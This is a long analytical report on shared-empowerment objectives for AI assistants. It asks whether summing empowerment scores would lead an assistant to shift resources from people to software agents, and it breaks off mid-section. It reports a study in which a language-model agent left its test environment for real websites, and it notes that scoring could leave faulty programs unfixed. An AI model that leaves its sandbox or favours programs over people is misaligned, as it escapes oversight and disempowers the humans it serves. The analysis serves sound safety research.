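# Software agents with large action spaces in AI objectives that maximize shared empowerment

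## What a shared empowerment objective is and why software agents might be counted

In artificial intelligence research, empowerment is a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what happens later. Researchers introduced it in 2005 as an inner drive for robots and simulated creatures, which would move to wherever they had the most control when they had no other goal. Several research groups have since proposed AI systems that try to raise someone else's empowerment, usually that of the person they work for. In this report, "the assistant" means such a system.

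A shared empowerment objective extends the proposal to a group. The assistant picks actions that raise a single score combining the empowerment of several agents. These could include software agents, which are programs that choose and take actions digitally, such as sending messages, editing files or placing orders. Their actions also have later effects, so they have empowerment too. A software agent may well have more empowerment than a person, since it can act faster, with more options and finer control. An assistant instructed to empower everyone might therefore mostly empower programs. No published study seems to treat this case directly, though the formulas for working it out are in print.

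### Empowerment as the capacity of a channel

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, were looking for a drive that would suit any animal or machine. Their examples include money, rank in a group of chimpanzees, and "mobility" in the board game Othello (the number of moves open to a player). Each is an advantage because it increases the number of different things one could do if one wanted to.

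To quantify this, Klyubin and colleagues used a model from communication theory in which a sender transmits a signal $X$, a receiver gets a possibly garbled signal $Y$, and the channel between them is a table of probabilities $p(y|x)$. They treated the agent's sequence of $n$ actions as $X$, the agent's own sensor reading $n$ steps later as $Y$, and the world as the channel.

Mutual information is the average amount that the received signal reveals about the transmitted one:

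$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x)\,p(y|x)\,\log_2 \frac{p(y|x)}{p(y)}.$$

The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Mutual information depends on how often the sender uses each signal. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the best case over all such frequencies, and empowerment is the capacity of the channel from actions to later sensor reading:

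$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n}).$$

Suppose an agent has four buttons and each lights a different lamp. Seeing which lamp is lit identifies the button. If the agent presses the buttons equally often, that is as much information as the answers to two yes-or-no questions, so empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If every button lights the same lamp, the lamp gives no information about which button was pressed, and empowerment is 0 bits. If the buttons are wired in pairs to two lamps, empowerment is 1 bit. Extra actions increase empowerment only if they lead to results that the sensor can tell apart.

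The number of steps $n$ is the horizon. In one experiment in the 2005 paper, an agent on an open grid can move in four directions or stay put. It can reach 5 cells in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five, so its five-step empowerment is $\log_2 61$, about 5.93 bits. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives the general ceiling on empowerment as $T \log_2 |\mathcal{A}|$ bits for $T$ steps with $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions at each. For the grid agent, five choices at each of five steps make 3,125 sequences and a ceiling of about 11.6 bits. Its empowerment is far lower because most of those sequences end in the same few cells.

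An agent's empowerment depends on what it can sense as well as what it can do. When Klyubin and colleagues added a box that the agent could push, five-step empowerment near the box rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could bring about different combinations of its own position and the box's. When they removed the box from the agent's sensor, the gain vanished. Many later papers replace the sensor reading with the state of the whole environment. That choice can favor programs over people, since a program may alter many details of a computer system that no person would notice.

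### What an agent could do and what it does

Capacity measures potential, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues stress that the action frequencies that attain the maximum are used to score a situation, not to predict anyone's behavior. Effective empowerment omits the maximization. It is the mutual information between actions and later states under the policies (rules for choosing actions) that the agents actually follow.

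In *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026), Ji, Levine and colleagues use a hiker to illustrate the difference between capacity and effective empowerment, a distinction they credit to earlier work by Capdepuy. A hiker who climbs to the peak and stays there has high capacity, because every trail down is open. The hiker has high effective empowerment when they take different trails on different occasions. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) describes capacity as a score for a state and effective empowerment as a score for a set of policies from that state. Effective empowerment can never exceed capacity, so it serves as a lower bound on capacity, as *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

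Capacity and effective empowerment can differ greatly. In the four-lamp example, an agent that presses one button 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time still has a capacity of 2 bits, but its effective empowerment is about 0.24 bits. A program that could issue any of a thousand commands with distinguishable results, but always issues the same one, has a capacity of almost 10 bits and an effective empowerment of zero. Whether the assistant counts such a program as powerful depends on which of the two quantities the designer chose.

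Capacity also doesn't account for whether the agent could work out what to do. Jacob Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* points out that some sequences of keystrokes, short enough for anyone to type today, would give them billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. A naive capacity calculation treats that money as within reach, though nobody can feasibly compute the sequence. People and programs differ in what they can compute, so the size of this error may differ between them.

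### Why an assistant might aim at someone else's empowerment

Helpful machines are usually designed to infer what a person wants from what the person does, and then to help bring it about. Inferring goals is hard because people act against their own goals, change them, or do not know them, and a small mistake in the inferred goal can lead to harmful help. Salge and Polani (2017) instead proposed empowerment as a general guide for how robots should treat people, in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*. An assistant that follows this guide needs to know which actions a person takes and how those actions affect the future, but not why the person takes them.

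Two studies provide some evidence that training an assistant to empower its partner can work. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) trained an assistant to raise the effective empowerment of a simulated partner in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored about 91 points, compared with 39 when the assistant inferred the partner's goals and 69 when it acted at random. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a coding assistant that writes the predictable parts of a program and stops where the programmer has a real decision to make. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong baseline 78% of the time.

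Keeping options open is only a stand-in for what people want. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child. The family then has fewer places it can go on vacation, but nobody would want an assistant to talk the couple out of having a child for that reason.

### Combining several agents in one score

With more than one agent to serve, the simplest objective is a weighted sum:

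$$W = \sum_{i \in \text{people}} w_i\,\mathcal{E}_i \;+ \sum_{j \in \text{software}} w_j\,\mathcal{E}_j .$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_i$ is the empowerment of agent $i$, by either definition, and $w_i$ is the weight the designer gives it. The first sum is the human term and the second is the software term. In a working system, each $\mathcal{E}_i$ would usually be a running total over the states the agent passes through, with later states discounted.

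Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the smallest version, which is the user's empowerment plus $\lambda$ times a bystander's. They call it a coalition objective and set it aside because they study an assistant that serves only one user. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, instead aggregate people's ability to attain goals, using a formula that favors the least powerful. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020) includes a measure called joint empowerment, the channel capacity from everyone's combined actions to the next state. This measure treats the group as a single organism, so it does not show who within the group holds control.

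A weighted sum makes sense only if one agent's bits can be compared with another's. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, present this comparability as a strength of the measure, because even an agent that changes its body completely still has a comparable empowerment value. But bits don't measure importance. Control over whether to have surgery and control over one binary setting in a configuration file can each come to exactly one bit, so the weights have to account for any difference in importance.

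The agents' terms in the objective are also not independent. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) computes empowerment for agents in a common environment and treats each agent's actions as noise in the other agents' channels. An assistant that gives one agent more room to act may therefore also lower another agent's score.

### Whether software agents belong in the sum

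The formula for empowerment does not require an agent to be human. Klyubin and colleagues defined empowerment for any apparatus with sensors and actuators. Myers and colleagues say that their method, which assumes a single human, amounts to maximizing the empowerment of all agents outside the assistant. In an office where half of those agents are programs, a designer who took that description literally would count the programs too.

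There are better reasons to count software agents than that an objective includes them by default. Many programs act on someone's behalf, so an assistant that locks a purchasing agent out of a system also takes options away from the person who sent it. Programs also share the environment with everyone else, and an assistant that treats them as passive objects will misjudge what happens when it changes permissions or uses up a common resource. Some AI systems might also have moral claims of their own.

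A person's own empowerment score may already include the usefulness of an agent acting on their behalf, which weakens that argument for counting the agent separately. Suppose a person can give an agent one of four errands, and the agent can bring about 1,024 distinguishable results. The person has 2 bits of empowerment and the agent has 10, for a sum of 12. But together they can still bring about only 1,024 results, or 10 bits, so the sum counts the person's choice twice. If the assistant leaves the agent out of the sum and then breaks it, the person's score still falls from 2 bits to 0, provided the time horizon is long enough. Damage to an agent that works overnight would not affect a score with a ten-minute horizon.

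Heitzig and Potham restrict their objective to humans, and they justify its strong protection of the weak by saying that human disempowerment is their main worry. On that view, adding programs to the score dilutes its focus on human power. Programs also lack natural units. Cannell describes agency as fluid and hierarchical, with brain hemispheres, companies and groups all qualifying as agents of a kind, and an engineer can quickly split one program into a hundred processes. Leaving software out still leaves a boundary problem, because the assistant must be able to recognize a human, which Heitzig and Potham expect to be difficult in very large settings.

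### What it would mean for software to outweigh people

"Programs will dominate the score" can mean several things, and they come apart.

Whether a program or a person has the larger empowerment score matters less than how much the assistant can change each score. An assistant compares the results of its available actions, so only differences between those results count. If a program has 40 bits of empowerment and a person has 10, and nothing the assistant can do will change the program's 40, then that number is the same for every action and doesn't affect the assistant's choice.

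The assistant favors whoever's empowerment it can raise the most with the resources it has. Suppose it can give away an hour of computing time, which would add 0.1 bits to a person's empowerment or 1 bit to a program's. With equal weights it gives the hour to the program, and it would choose the person only if the person's weight were more than ten times the program's. The choice is the same whether the program started at 40 bits or at 2. The assistant also accepts a loss to people whenever the weighted gain to software exceeds the weighted loss to people. For example, with equal weights it would take an action that lowers one person's empowerment by 1 bit and raises that of three programs by half a bit each, because the total rises by 0.5 bits.

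Empowerment also differs from effective power, meaning what an agent can really bring about. A program that can write any of a million distinct strings to a file nobody reads has about 20 bits of empowerment if the file is part of the state, but almost no effective power. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a general version of this for a human user. They show that an assistant that maximizes empowerment can prefer an interface that gives the person vast influence over things irrelevant to any goal they might have over one that would let them attain all their goals.

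Conversely, a program with a weight of zero adds nothing to the score but may still grow powerful. Heitzig and Potham raise this possibility for their own objective, which counts only humans. A robot that does research to help a person, and reports everything it finds, may make discoveries that only it can understand and use, and so gain more power than the person it serves. They think it is debatable whether this is a problem as long as the person gains power too.

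## How speed, number of options and precision turn into bits

Software can have more options than a person, work through more channels at once, control things more finely and act faster. These advantages raise empowerment at very different rates. They are easiest to compare in a world without noise, where every sequence of actions has one definite result. Empowerment there is the logarithm of the number of results that the sensor can tell apart. The sensor adds a second ceiling to the one set by the agent's actions:

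$$\mathcal{E} \le \min\left(n \log_2 |\mathcal{A}|,\; \log_2 |\mathcal{Y}|\right).$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions available at each step, and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of different readings the sensor can show at the end. An agent with a million commands has at most 1 bit of empowerment if its sensor shows only whether a light is on.

### Options and parallel channels

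Because of the logarithm, doubling the number of options adds at most one bit per step, however many options the agent had before. A person who picks one of 10 menu items has about 3.3 bits for that choice. A program with 1,000 commands, each with a different result, has about 10 bits, which is three times as many bits from a hundred times as many options.

Options that lead to the same result add nothing to a program's empowerment, so a long command list can make that empowerment look greater than it is. Ten ways to delete a file count as one action if the sensor shows only that the file is gone.

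Adding parallel channels increases empowerment much more than adding options to a single channel. Suppose a program controls ten separate accounts and has four options in each. It can choose among $4^{10}$, or about a million, combinations, which gives it 20 bits, compared with 2 bits for one account. A single account with forty options would give it only 5.3 bits. The bits add up like this only if the channels are independent and the sensor covers each one. Ten copies of a program that all write to the same setting have no more empowerment together than one copy, since only the last value survives. Agents in a shared environment can also disturb one another's channels, and then their capacities do not simply add.

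### Precision

Steering a car or naming a price involves a quantity that can take any value in a range. The agent has infinitely many options, and only noise keeps its empowerment finite. In the standard model of such a channel, which assumes bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise, the capacity for each dimension under control is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2} \log_2\left(1 + \frac{P}{N}\right) \text{ bits},$$

where $P$ is the variance that the agent can give its signal and $N$ is the variance of the noise. Shah and colleagues use a matrix version of this formula. It includes a limit on each agent's total control power, and a matrix that selects the parts of the future state that the agent senses.

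Suppose a person sets a dial with a typical error one-tenth as large as the typical spread of the settings they choose. The signal-to-noise ratio $P/N$ is $10^2 = 100$, and the capacity is about 3.3 bits. A program whose error is 100 times smaller has a ratio of a million and a capacity of about 10 bits. So being 100 times more precise adds 6.6 bits, about the same as having 100 times as many options, because finer control makes more settings distinguishable.

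Spreading the same power over more dimensions usually adds more capacity than raising precision in one. If the person with the ratio of 100 divided that power equally among ten equally noisy dials, the ratio for each would fall to 10, but total capacity would rise from 3.3 to 17.3 bits.

The formula has no upper limit as noise approaches zero, so Shah and colleagues add sensor noise to keep capacity finite. The designer must choose how much noise to add, and this choice matters a great deal for software because digital values often have almost none. A program that can set a price between $0 and $100 to the nearest cent has about 10,000 options, or 13.3 bits. If it can set the price to six decimal places and the sensor registers them all, it has 26.6 bits, though no customer would notice the difference.

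### What speed is worth

A faster agent takes more steps in the same time. In ten seconds, a person who acts once a second takes 10 steps, and a program that acts 100 times a second takes 1,000. How much the program gains from the extra steps depends on how much of its activity the environment preserves.

On the open grid of Klyubin and colleagues, an agent can reach $2n^2 + 2n + 1$ cells in $n$ steps. The person can reach 221 cells in 10 steps, which gives 7.8 bits of empowerment. The program can reach 2,002,001 cells in 1,000 steps, which gives 20.9 bits. The program acts 100 times as fast but has less than three times the empowerment, because a step left cancels a step right and the sensor shows only the final position.

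Now suppose each step adds one of four symbols to a lasting record, and the sensor reads the whole record. No two sequences leave the same record, so every step contributes its full 2 bits. The person has 20 bits and the program has 2,000.

In some environments, extra speed adds even less empowerment than it does in the grid. Klyubin and colleagues also computed empowerment in a walled maze of 100 cells. With ten steps, it ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, depending on where the agent started. More steps could not raise it above $\log_2 100$, or 6.64 bits.

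| Environment | Person: 10 steps | Program: 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Maze of 100 cells | 4.5 to 6.4 bits | at most 6.6 bits |
| Open grid | 7.8 bits | 20.9 bits |
| Lasting record, four symbols | 20 bits | 2,000 bits |

Much of what software acts on resembles the lasting record. Saving a new file normally leaves the old ones in place. A ledger keeps every entry in order, and an accountant corrects a mistake by adding another entry. A message stays in the recipient's inbox whatever the sender does next. Movement through physical space more often resembles the grid or the maze. Someone who walks to the kitchen and back leaves the office much as it was.

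The division is not strict. People write records too, and a program that changes one on/off setting a million times leaves only the last value. Storage is also limited, so a log that holds 1,000 bits before overwriting its oldest entries can contribute at most 1,000 bits, however fast the program writes.

An assistant could also buy speed for a program. Anthropic sells a fast mode for its language model Claude Fable 5.2. The mode generates text up to 2.5 times as fast at double the price, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). Acting 2.5 times as fast would add about 2.6 bits for an agent on the grid, and would multiply the total number of bits by 2.5 for an agent that writes to a lasting record.

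### How much people and programs put out

Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behavior carries only about 10 bits per second. For each task, they asked how many different actions a person might take in a given time, accounted for some actions being more likely than others, and ignored variations that don't affect the task.

Their main example is typing. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or two a second. At five characters per word and about 1 bit per character, that comes to 10 bits per second. A character carries much less information than the number of keys suggests because English is predictable. Expert typists slow down sharply when typing random characters. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that a typist could produce on the order of 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second.

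Other tasks gave similar results. A champion who solves Rubik's cubes blindfolded studied the cube for 5.5 seconds and took in 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. Professional players of the video game StarCraft also reach about 10 bits per second. The highest figures in Zheng and Meister's survey are between 28 and 50 bits per second, for speech, reading and recognizing objects.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a far higher rate, though he accepted the estimate for conscious tasks (The New York Times, 2024). In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) argues that the estimate measures how fast people make high-level choices, such as which face of a cube to turn next, while the body and practiced routines supply the detailed finger movements.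 Jiang adds that the brain may contain a faster stream of plans than behavior reveals, and that the size of this stream is an open empirical question.

An example from Paradromics, a brain implant company with a commercial interest in the subject, illustrates how much the choice of actions matters. Describing the posture of 14 major joint groups, with ten positions each, ten times a second, takes about 465 bits per second. This figure describes the body rather than measuring what anyone can deliberately choose, and no one could move every joint to any position in a tenth of a second.

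These objections matter more for empowerment than for Zheng and Meister's purpose. Zheng and Meister could ignore how hard a typist strikes the keys because the task was to produce text. Empowerment is defined without a task, so it does not exclude the force of a keystroke if the typist can control it and the sensor registers it. The designer therefore has to decide whether to include it in the score.

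The available figures for software speed are in tokens, the word fragments that language models generate. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) cites measurements in which Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. At the model's price of $40 per million output tokens, $26.54 buys at most about 660,000 tokens, so the average speed was no more than about 250 tokens per second. A token is roughly four characters of English, so at 1 bit per character the ceiling is about 1,000 bits per second, the output of about a hundred typists. This rough conversion agrees with Zheng and Meister's expectation that machine cognition would run at kilobits per second.

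Much of that output may be intermediate reasoning that never reaches anyone. If a 45-minute task ends in a 1,000-word answer, the answer carries about 5,000 bits by the same calculation, while a typist would enter 27,000 in the same time. So a single copy of a very capable model can produce fewer bits than a typist if the designer counts only what leaves the model.

Software's advantage is much clearer when it runs in parallel. Zheng and Meister describe human thought as strictly serial. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. Meister told Scientific American that almost nothing is known about why people can't have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits per second. A company can do something similar by running 1,000 copies of a model. If each copy wrote a different 1,000-word answer in 45 minutes, together they would produce 5 million bits, about 185 times as many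 as the typist.

The hardware for running agents in parallel is growing quickly. An October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped on AI chips through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on the most advanced models, or billions on efficient open models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing capacity.

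### Why output is only a ceiling on influence

An agent cannot leave more information in the world than its actions contain. In symbols,

$$I(A; S) \le H(A),$$

where $A$ is the agent's actions, $S$ is the later state, and $H(A)$ is the entropy of the actions, meaning the average information in learning which ones the agent took. The output rates above are estimates of $H(A)$ per second, so they limit effective empowerment. The limit on capacity depends instead on all the outputs the agent could produce, including ones it never does.

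A program's actual influence can be far below either limit, because later states may not contain the information it puts out. A spam filter may delete a message before anyone reads it, a second program may overwrite a file, or a server may reject a thousand different requests with the same error.

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured this influence directly. They estimated effective empowerment as the mutual information between one action and a later state, averaged over the situations that the agent encounters:

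$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_t}\left[\, I(a_t; s_{t+\tau} \mid s_t)\, \right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $\tau$ is a random delay. Longer delays are less likely, and a discount factor $\gamma$ controls how quickly their probability falls. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the average delay is nine steps.

Counting how often each action leads to each state does not work well for text, because two differently worded web pages may describe the same situation. Song and colleagues used a language model to turn observations and actions into lists of numbers that capture their meaning. They then trained networks to pick out the true later observation from a set that also contained observations from other runs. One prediction used only the current observation, and the other also used the agent's action. The more knowing the action helped,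 the more influence it had. In text versions of a grid puzzle and the Tower of Hanoi, where exact calculation was possible, the estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values.

Song and colleagues then applied the method to WebArena, a set of simulated websites. Three OpenAI models averaged between 0.36 and 0.71 bits per action across models and sites. These models are much weaker than those of late 2026, but the results show how far an agent's output can exceed its influence. By the typing estimate, an agent that writes 40 words of reasoning before it clicks a link has put out about 200 bits, while the click itself has an influence of less than 1 bit. The reasoning still matters, because effective empowerment in the grid puzzle fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits when Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason before acting.

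Access can matter more than the amount of text an agent types, because a valid password may be no longer than an invalid one, but only the valid one changes what the agent can do next. On a modified shopping site, the agent first had to find a username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o with a short memory logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid credentials scored an average of 0.27 bits, while invalid entries scored about −0.09. True mutual information can't be negative, so the negative score is an approximation error.

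On three of the four WebArena sites, agents with higher effective empowerment performed better at their tasks, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. On the fourth site there was no such relationship, and the correlation across all four was only 0.39.

Some failures raised an agent's empowerment score. On a simulated version of Reddit, a Qwen model left the test environment for real websites in 40% of its runs, and the variety of pages it visited inflated its score while it failed its tasks. In a simulated retail help desk, smaller models made up many different invalid commands, received many different error messages, and scored higher than a larger model. An assistant that used these scores could have a reason to leave a malfunctioning program unfixed.

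### How modelling choices change the ranking

Song and colleagues compared models with one another using one set of definitions. Comparing a person with a program requires further choices, and a different choice can reverse the result. For example, a typist might produce 10 bits per second while a program writes 100 log entries per second, each one of four kinds. All the text and log entries are lasting records.

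| How the designer scores the two agents | Typist | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Per step (one second of typing or one log entry) | 10 bits | 2 bits |
| Per second, with all text and log entries visible | 10 bits | 200 bits |
| Per second, with posture as the person's action | about 465 bits | 200 bits |
| Per second, with the log visible only as a light with eight colors | 10 bits | at most 3 bits |
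| Over the first four minutes, if the program takes four minutes to start | 2,400 bits | 0 bits |

The choice of time step determines whether an agent's speed affects its score. Scores per second fully reflect speed, but scores per step don't depend on how often the agent acts. The WebArena results are per step, so an agent that clicked ten times as fast, with the same effects, would have the same score.

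Whether the typist or the program scores higher depends on which actions the designer lists. The typist scores below the program if the designer counts only text, but far above it if the designer accepts Paradromics' description of posture. The designer also has a choice in listing the program's actions, and could treat "send the report" as one action or each character in the report as a separate one.

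A sensor that covers the complete state of a computer system registers every log entry, but nothing the typist says to a colleague across the desk. A sensor that covers only what people in the office would notice may register the log only as the color of a status light. Using the same sensor for both agents makes the comparison consistent, but the sensor may still register more of one agent's effects than the other's.

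The length of the horizon can also reverse the ranking. O'Shei's figures for Fable 5.2 include a delay of more than four minutes before the first token. Over a horizon shorter than the delay, a model this slow to start has no effect on the outside world, so the typist is ahead. But if the program in the table started after exactly four minutes, it would overtake the typist about 13 seconds later.

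The same per-step discount factor gives agents that act at different speeds different horizons in clock time. If the designer sets $\gamma = 0.9$ per step for both agents, the average delay for each is nine steps. That is nine seconds for someone who acts once a second, but less than a tenth of a second for the program. The designer can avoid this difference by discounting by clock time, but the program then fits 900 steps into the same nine seconds and regains its full speed advantage wherever its actions leave lasting records.

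Even with a common clock and sensor, a change of settings can raise a program's empowerment score without adding to its effective power. For example, if the program's log is part of the state, logging every intermediate step instead of only the final result may raise the score by thousands of bits.

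## When adding up empowerment favors software agents

An assistant that maximizes the sum of a program's and a person's empowerment scores can give nothing to the program even if its score is far higher, because an agent that already has many resources may gain very little from more. But a group of programs that starts with no resources can gain so much from each additional one that the assistant gives people almost none.

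### Dividing 1,000 units

Suppose an assistant has 1,000 units of a resource, such as hours of computing time, to divide between a person and some software. The person gets $x$ units and the software gets $y$. The person starts with nothing, and $x$ units let them choose among $1+x$ distinguishable results, so the human term is $\log_2(1+x)$. The numbers are illustrative.

If the software is a single program that already holds a million units, the assistant maximizes

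$$\log_2(1+x) + \log_2(1{,}000{,}000+y).$$

The program starts with 19.9 bits and the person with none. The first unit would give the person a second option, worth a full bit, but would add only 0.0000014 bits to the program's score. Even the last of the 1,000 units is worth about 1,000 times as much to the person as to the program, so the assistant gives the person all of them. If it could also take units away from the program, it would transfer them until each side had about half a million options.

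Now replace the program with 100 agents that start with nothing and all benefit from every unit the software receives. A permission that covers all the agents would work this way, and so would an improvement to the code they run. The objective becomes

$$\log_2(1+x) + 100\,\log_2(1+y).$$

The same formula describes one program with 100 parallel channels, if each unit improves all of them. A single unit is worth 1 bit to the person and 100 bits to the software. The software's gains shrink as $y$ grows, and the two sides gain equally from a little more when

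$$\frac{1}{1+x} = \frac{100}{1+y}.$$

Since $x + y = 1{,}000$, this gives $x = 901/101$, or about 8.9 units. The person ends up with 3.3 bits and the software with about 995. If there are 99 units or fewer to divide, the person gets none, because the software gains more from every part of the total than the person would.

The assistant would also take units that the person already had. If the person started with all 1,000 and the assistant could move them freely, it would transfer about 991 to the software. The person's score would fall from 10 bits to 3.3.

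The result is similar if the 100 agents have to split the software's units among themselves. Each agent, including the person, then gets $1{,}000/101$, or about 9.9 units. The shares are equal, but the person has only about 1% of the resource. The larger group gets most of the resource, whether it consists of software or people. With 100 people and one program, the program would get 9.9 units.

### The general condition

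Each term in these examples has the form $k \log_2(s+r)$, apart from constants that do not affect the choice. Here $r$ is what the assistant gives, $s$ is what the recipient already has, and $k$ is the number of agents or channels that each unit serves. If the designer also gives the term a weight $w$, a little more of the resource raises the objective at a rate proportional to

$$\frac{wk}{s+r}.$$

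The assistant gives to whichever side has the highest rate, which lowers that side's rate until another side catches up. The final shares are

$$r = \max(0,\; \mu w k - s),$$

where $\mu$ is the number that makes the shares add up to the total.

Engineers call this method water-filling. Lecture notes from McGill University derive it for dividing transmission power among channels with different amounts of noise. Xie's *Lecture 19* applies it to a Christmas budget in which each extra copy of a gift is worth less than the last, and gifts above a certain price get no money. Shah and colleagues already use it on a smaller scale in empowerment calculations, to divide one agent's control power among the different ways it can influence its own future.

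The name comes from picturing the resource as water poured into a container with connected sections. Each section has width $wk$ and already holds an amount $s$. The water flows to wherever the level is lowest. The program with a million units is a narrow section already filled high, so the water goes to the person. The 100 agents together are an almost empty section 100 times as wide as the person's, so they get nearly all of the water.

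A program's efficiency affects the division much less than its width does. Suppose a single program gets 100 times as many options from each unit as the person does, so that its term is $\log_2(1+100y)$. This equals $\log_2(0.01+y)$ plus a constant, which doesn't affect the division. The program therefore behaves like one that starts with 0.01 units instead of 1, and the person still gets 499.5 of the 1,000 units.

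| Software term | What it could describe | Person's share of 1,000 units | Person's share of 1,000,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\log_2(1{,}000{,}000+y)$ | One program that already has a million units | 1,000 | 999,999.5 |
| $\log_2(1+100y)$ | One program that is 100 times as efficient as the person | 499.5 | about 500,000 |
| $2\log_2(1+y)$ | Roughly, one program that uses its units for more steps on an open grid | 333 | 333,333 |
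| $100\log_2(1+y/100)$ | 100 agents that split the software's units | 9.9 | 9,901 |
| $100\log_2(1+y)$ | 100 agents or channels that all benefit from each unit | 8.9 | 9,900 |
| $0.1y$ | A lasting record that gains 0.1 bits per unit | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| $2y$ | A lasting record that gains 2 bits per unit | 0 | 0 |

With equal weights, software gets the next unit whenever it would turn that unit into more bits than the person would. Parallel channels and additional agents help software do this by raising $k$. Speed helps only a little where steps cancel out, as on the grid, but it helps a lot where every step leaves a lasting record.

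A large starting stock can hide the agents' advantage in numbers. If each of the 100 agents already had a million units, the assistant would give everything to the person until they had 9,999 units, and only then start giving to the agents as well. With 1,000 such agents, it would start giving to them just before the person had 1,000 units.

Adding agents increases the software term only if the scoring method credits each agent with separate influence. For example, 100 copies of a program might write to one setting with 16 possible values, in random order, with the last value surviving. One copy alone would have 4 bits of empowerment. If the designer scores each copy as though the others were idle, the sum is 400 bits. If the designer treats the others' actions as random noise, each copy has about 0.001 bits, and the sum is about 0.1. Together, the copies can still choose among only 16 values,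 so they have no more power than one copy. The first method would therefore let anyone enlarge the software term by splitting one program into many.

### Whether the logarithm already prevents domination

One objection is that a plain sum already protects people, because empowerment is a logarithm. A program with a million times as many options as a person scores only 20 bits more, and each additional option adds less than the last.

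The objection is right about one program with one channel, if extra resources give it more options or finer precision in that channel. The person then gets about half of the 1,000 units if the program is 100 times as efficient, and all of them if the program already has many resources.

The logarithm in empowerment does not produce diminishing returns when extra resources give an agent more independent choices. The number of possible results then grows exponentially with the number of choices, which cancels the logarithm, so each additional choice adds as many bits as the one before.

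The lasting record is an extreme case. If each unit adds 0.1 bits to a program's record, the assistant gives the person 13.4 units, the point at which the person's gain falls to 0.1 bits per unit, and gives the program the rest. The person still gets 13.4 units if there are a million to divide instead of 1,000. If each unit adds 2 bits to the record, the person gets nothing, because their gain starts at only 1.44 bits per unit.

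People's scores can also rise in proportion to their resources. Heitzig and Potham suggest this could happen if a person pays others to make independent choices on their behalf. But if both terms in a plain sum are proportional to resources, maximizing the sum gives all the resources to the side with the higher rate, even if that rate is only 1% higher.

Current prices suggest software's rate could be much higher. At $40 per million output tokens, the price used in the earlier estimate of software speed, one dollar buys 25,000 tokens, or about 100,000 bits by the same rough conversion. A typist who earns $20 an hour and types 10 bits per second produces 1,800 bits per dollar. Both figures measure output, which could have far less influence than its bit count, so the comparison only illustrates how large the gap might be.

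A person's own channel capacity can also rise only so far. Someone who picks one of ten menu items every minute can convey at most about 199 bits in an hour. Hiring helpers may make those choices more consequential, but it cannot raise the person's empowerment above 199 bits unless the person can also give more varied or more frequent instructions. A program that can use extra computing time to act more often can keep raising its empowerment until it runs out of storage or of things to affect.

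In moral philosophy, a "utility monster" is a being that gets so much more benefit from resources than anyone else that maximizing total benefit means giving it everything. Heitzig and Potham point out that their measure of how well a person can attain any one goal avoids this problem because it always lies between 0 and 1. Empowerment in bits has no fixed upper limit. Their assistant also divides resources equally between two people whose power rises in proportion to what they receive, because their objective gives extra weight to the less powerful person. Under a plain sum, every division would score the same.

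### Objectives that researchers have already tried

Several published objectives combine different agents' empowerment, but in their tests the agents had similar abilities or the weights were never put under pressure.

The closest to a weighted sum is coupled empowerment maximization, which Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton applied to computer game companions in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (2016). The companion is a software-controlled character that accompanies a human player through rooms and corridors full of enemies. It chooses the action that maximizes

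$$0.5\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{player}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{companion}} + 0.3\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{transfer}}.$$

The transfer term is the channel capacity from the companion's actions to what the player later senses. It rewards the companion for staying where it can affect the player's situation.

Guckelsberger and colleagues found these weights experimentally, by testing the companion in a few small scenarios. In one, an enemy was about to shoot the player, and the companion killed the enemy whenever the player's weight was above zero. In another, the companion's own empowerment term discouraged it from entering a narrow corridor, where it would have less room to move, but a transfer weight of at least 0.3 made it follow the player in. When enemies threatened both characters, the companion saved itself first if the player would only be hurt, but sacrificed itself if the player would otherwise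 die.

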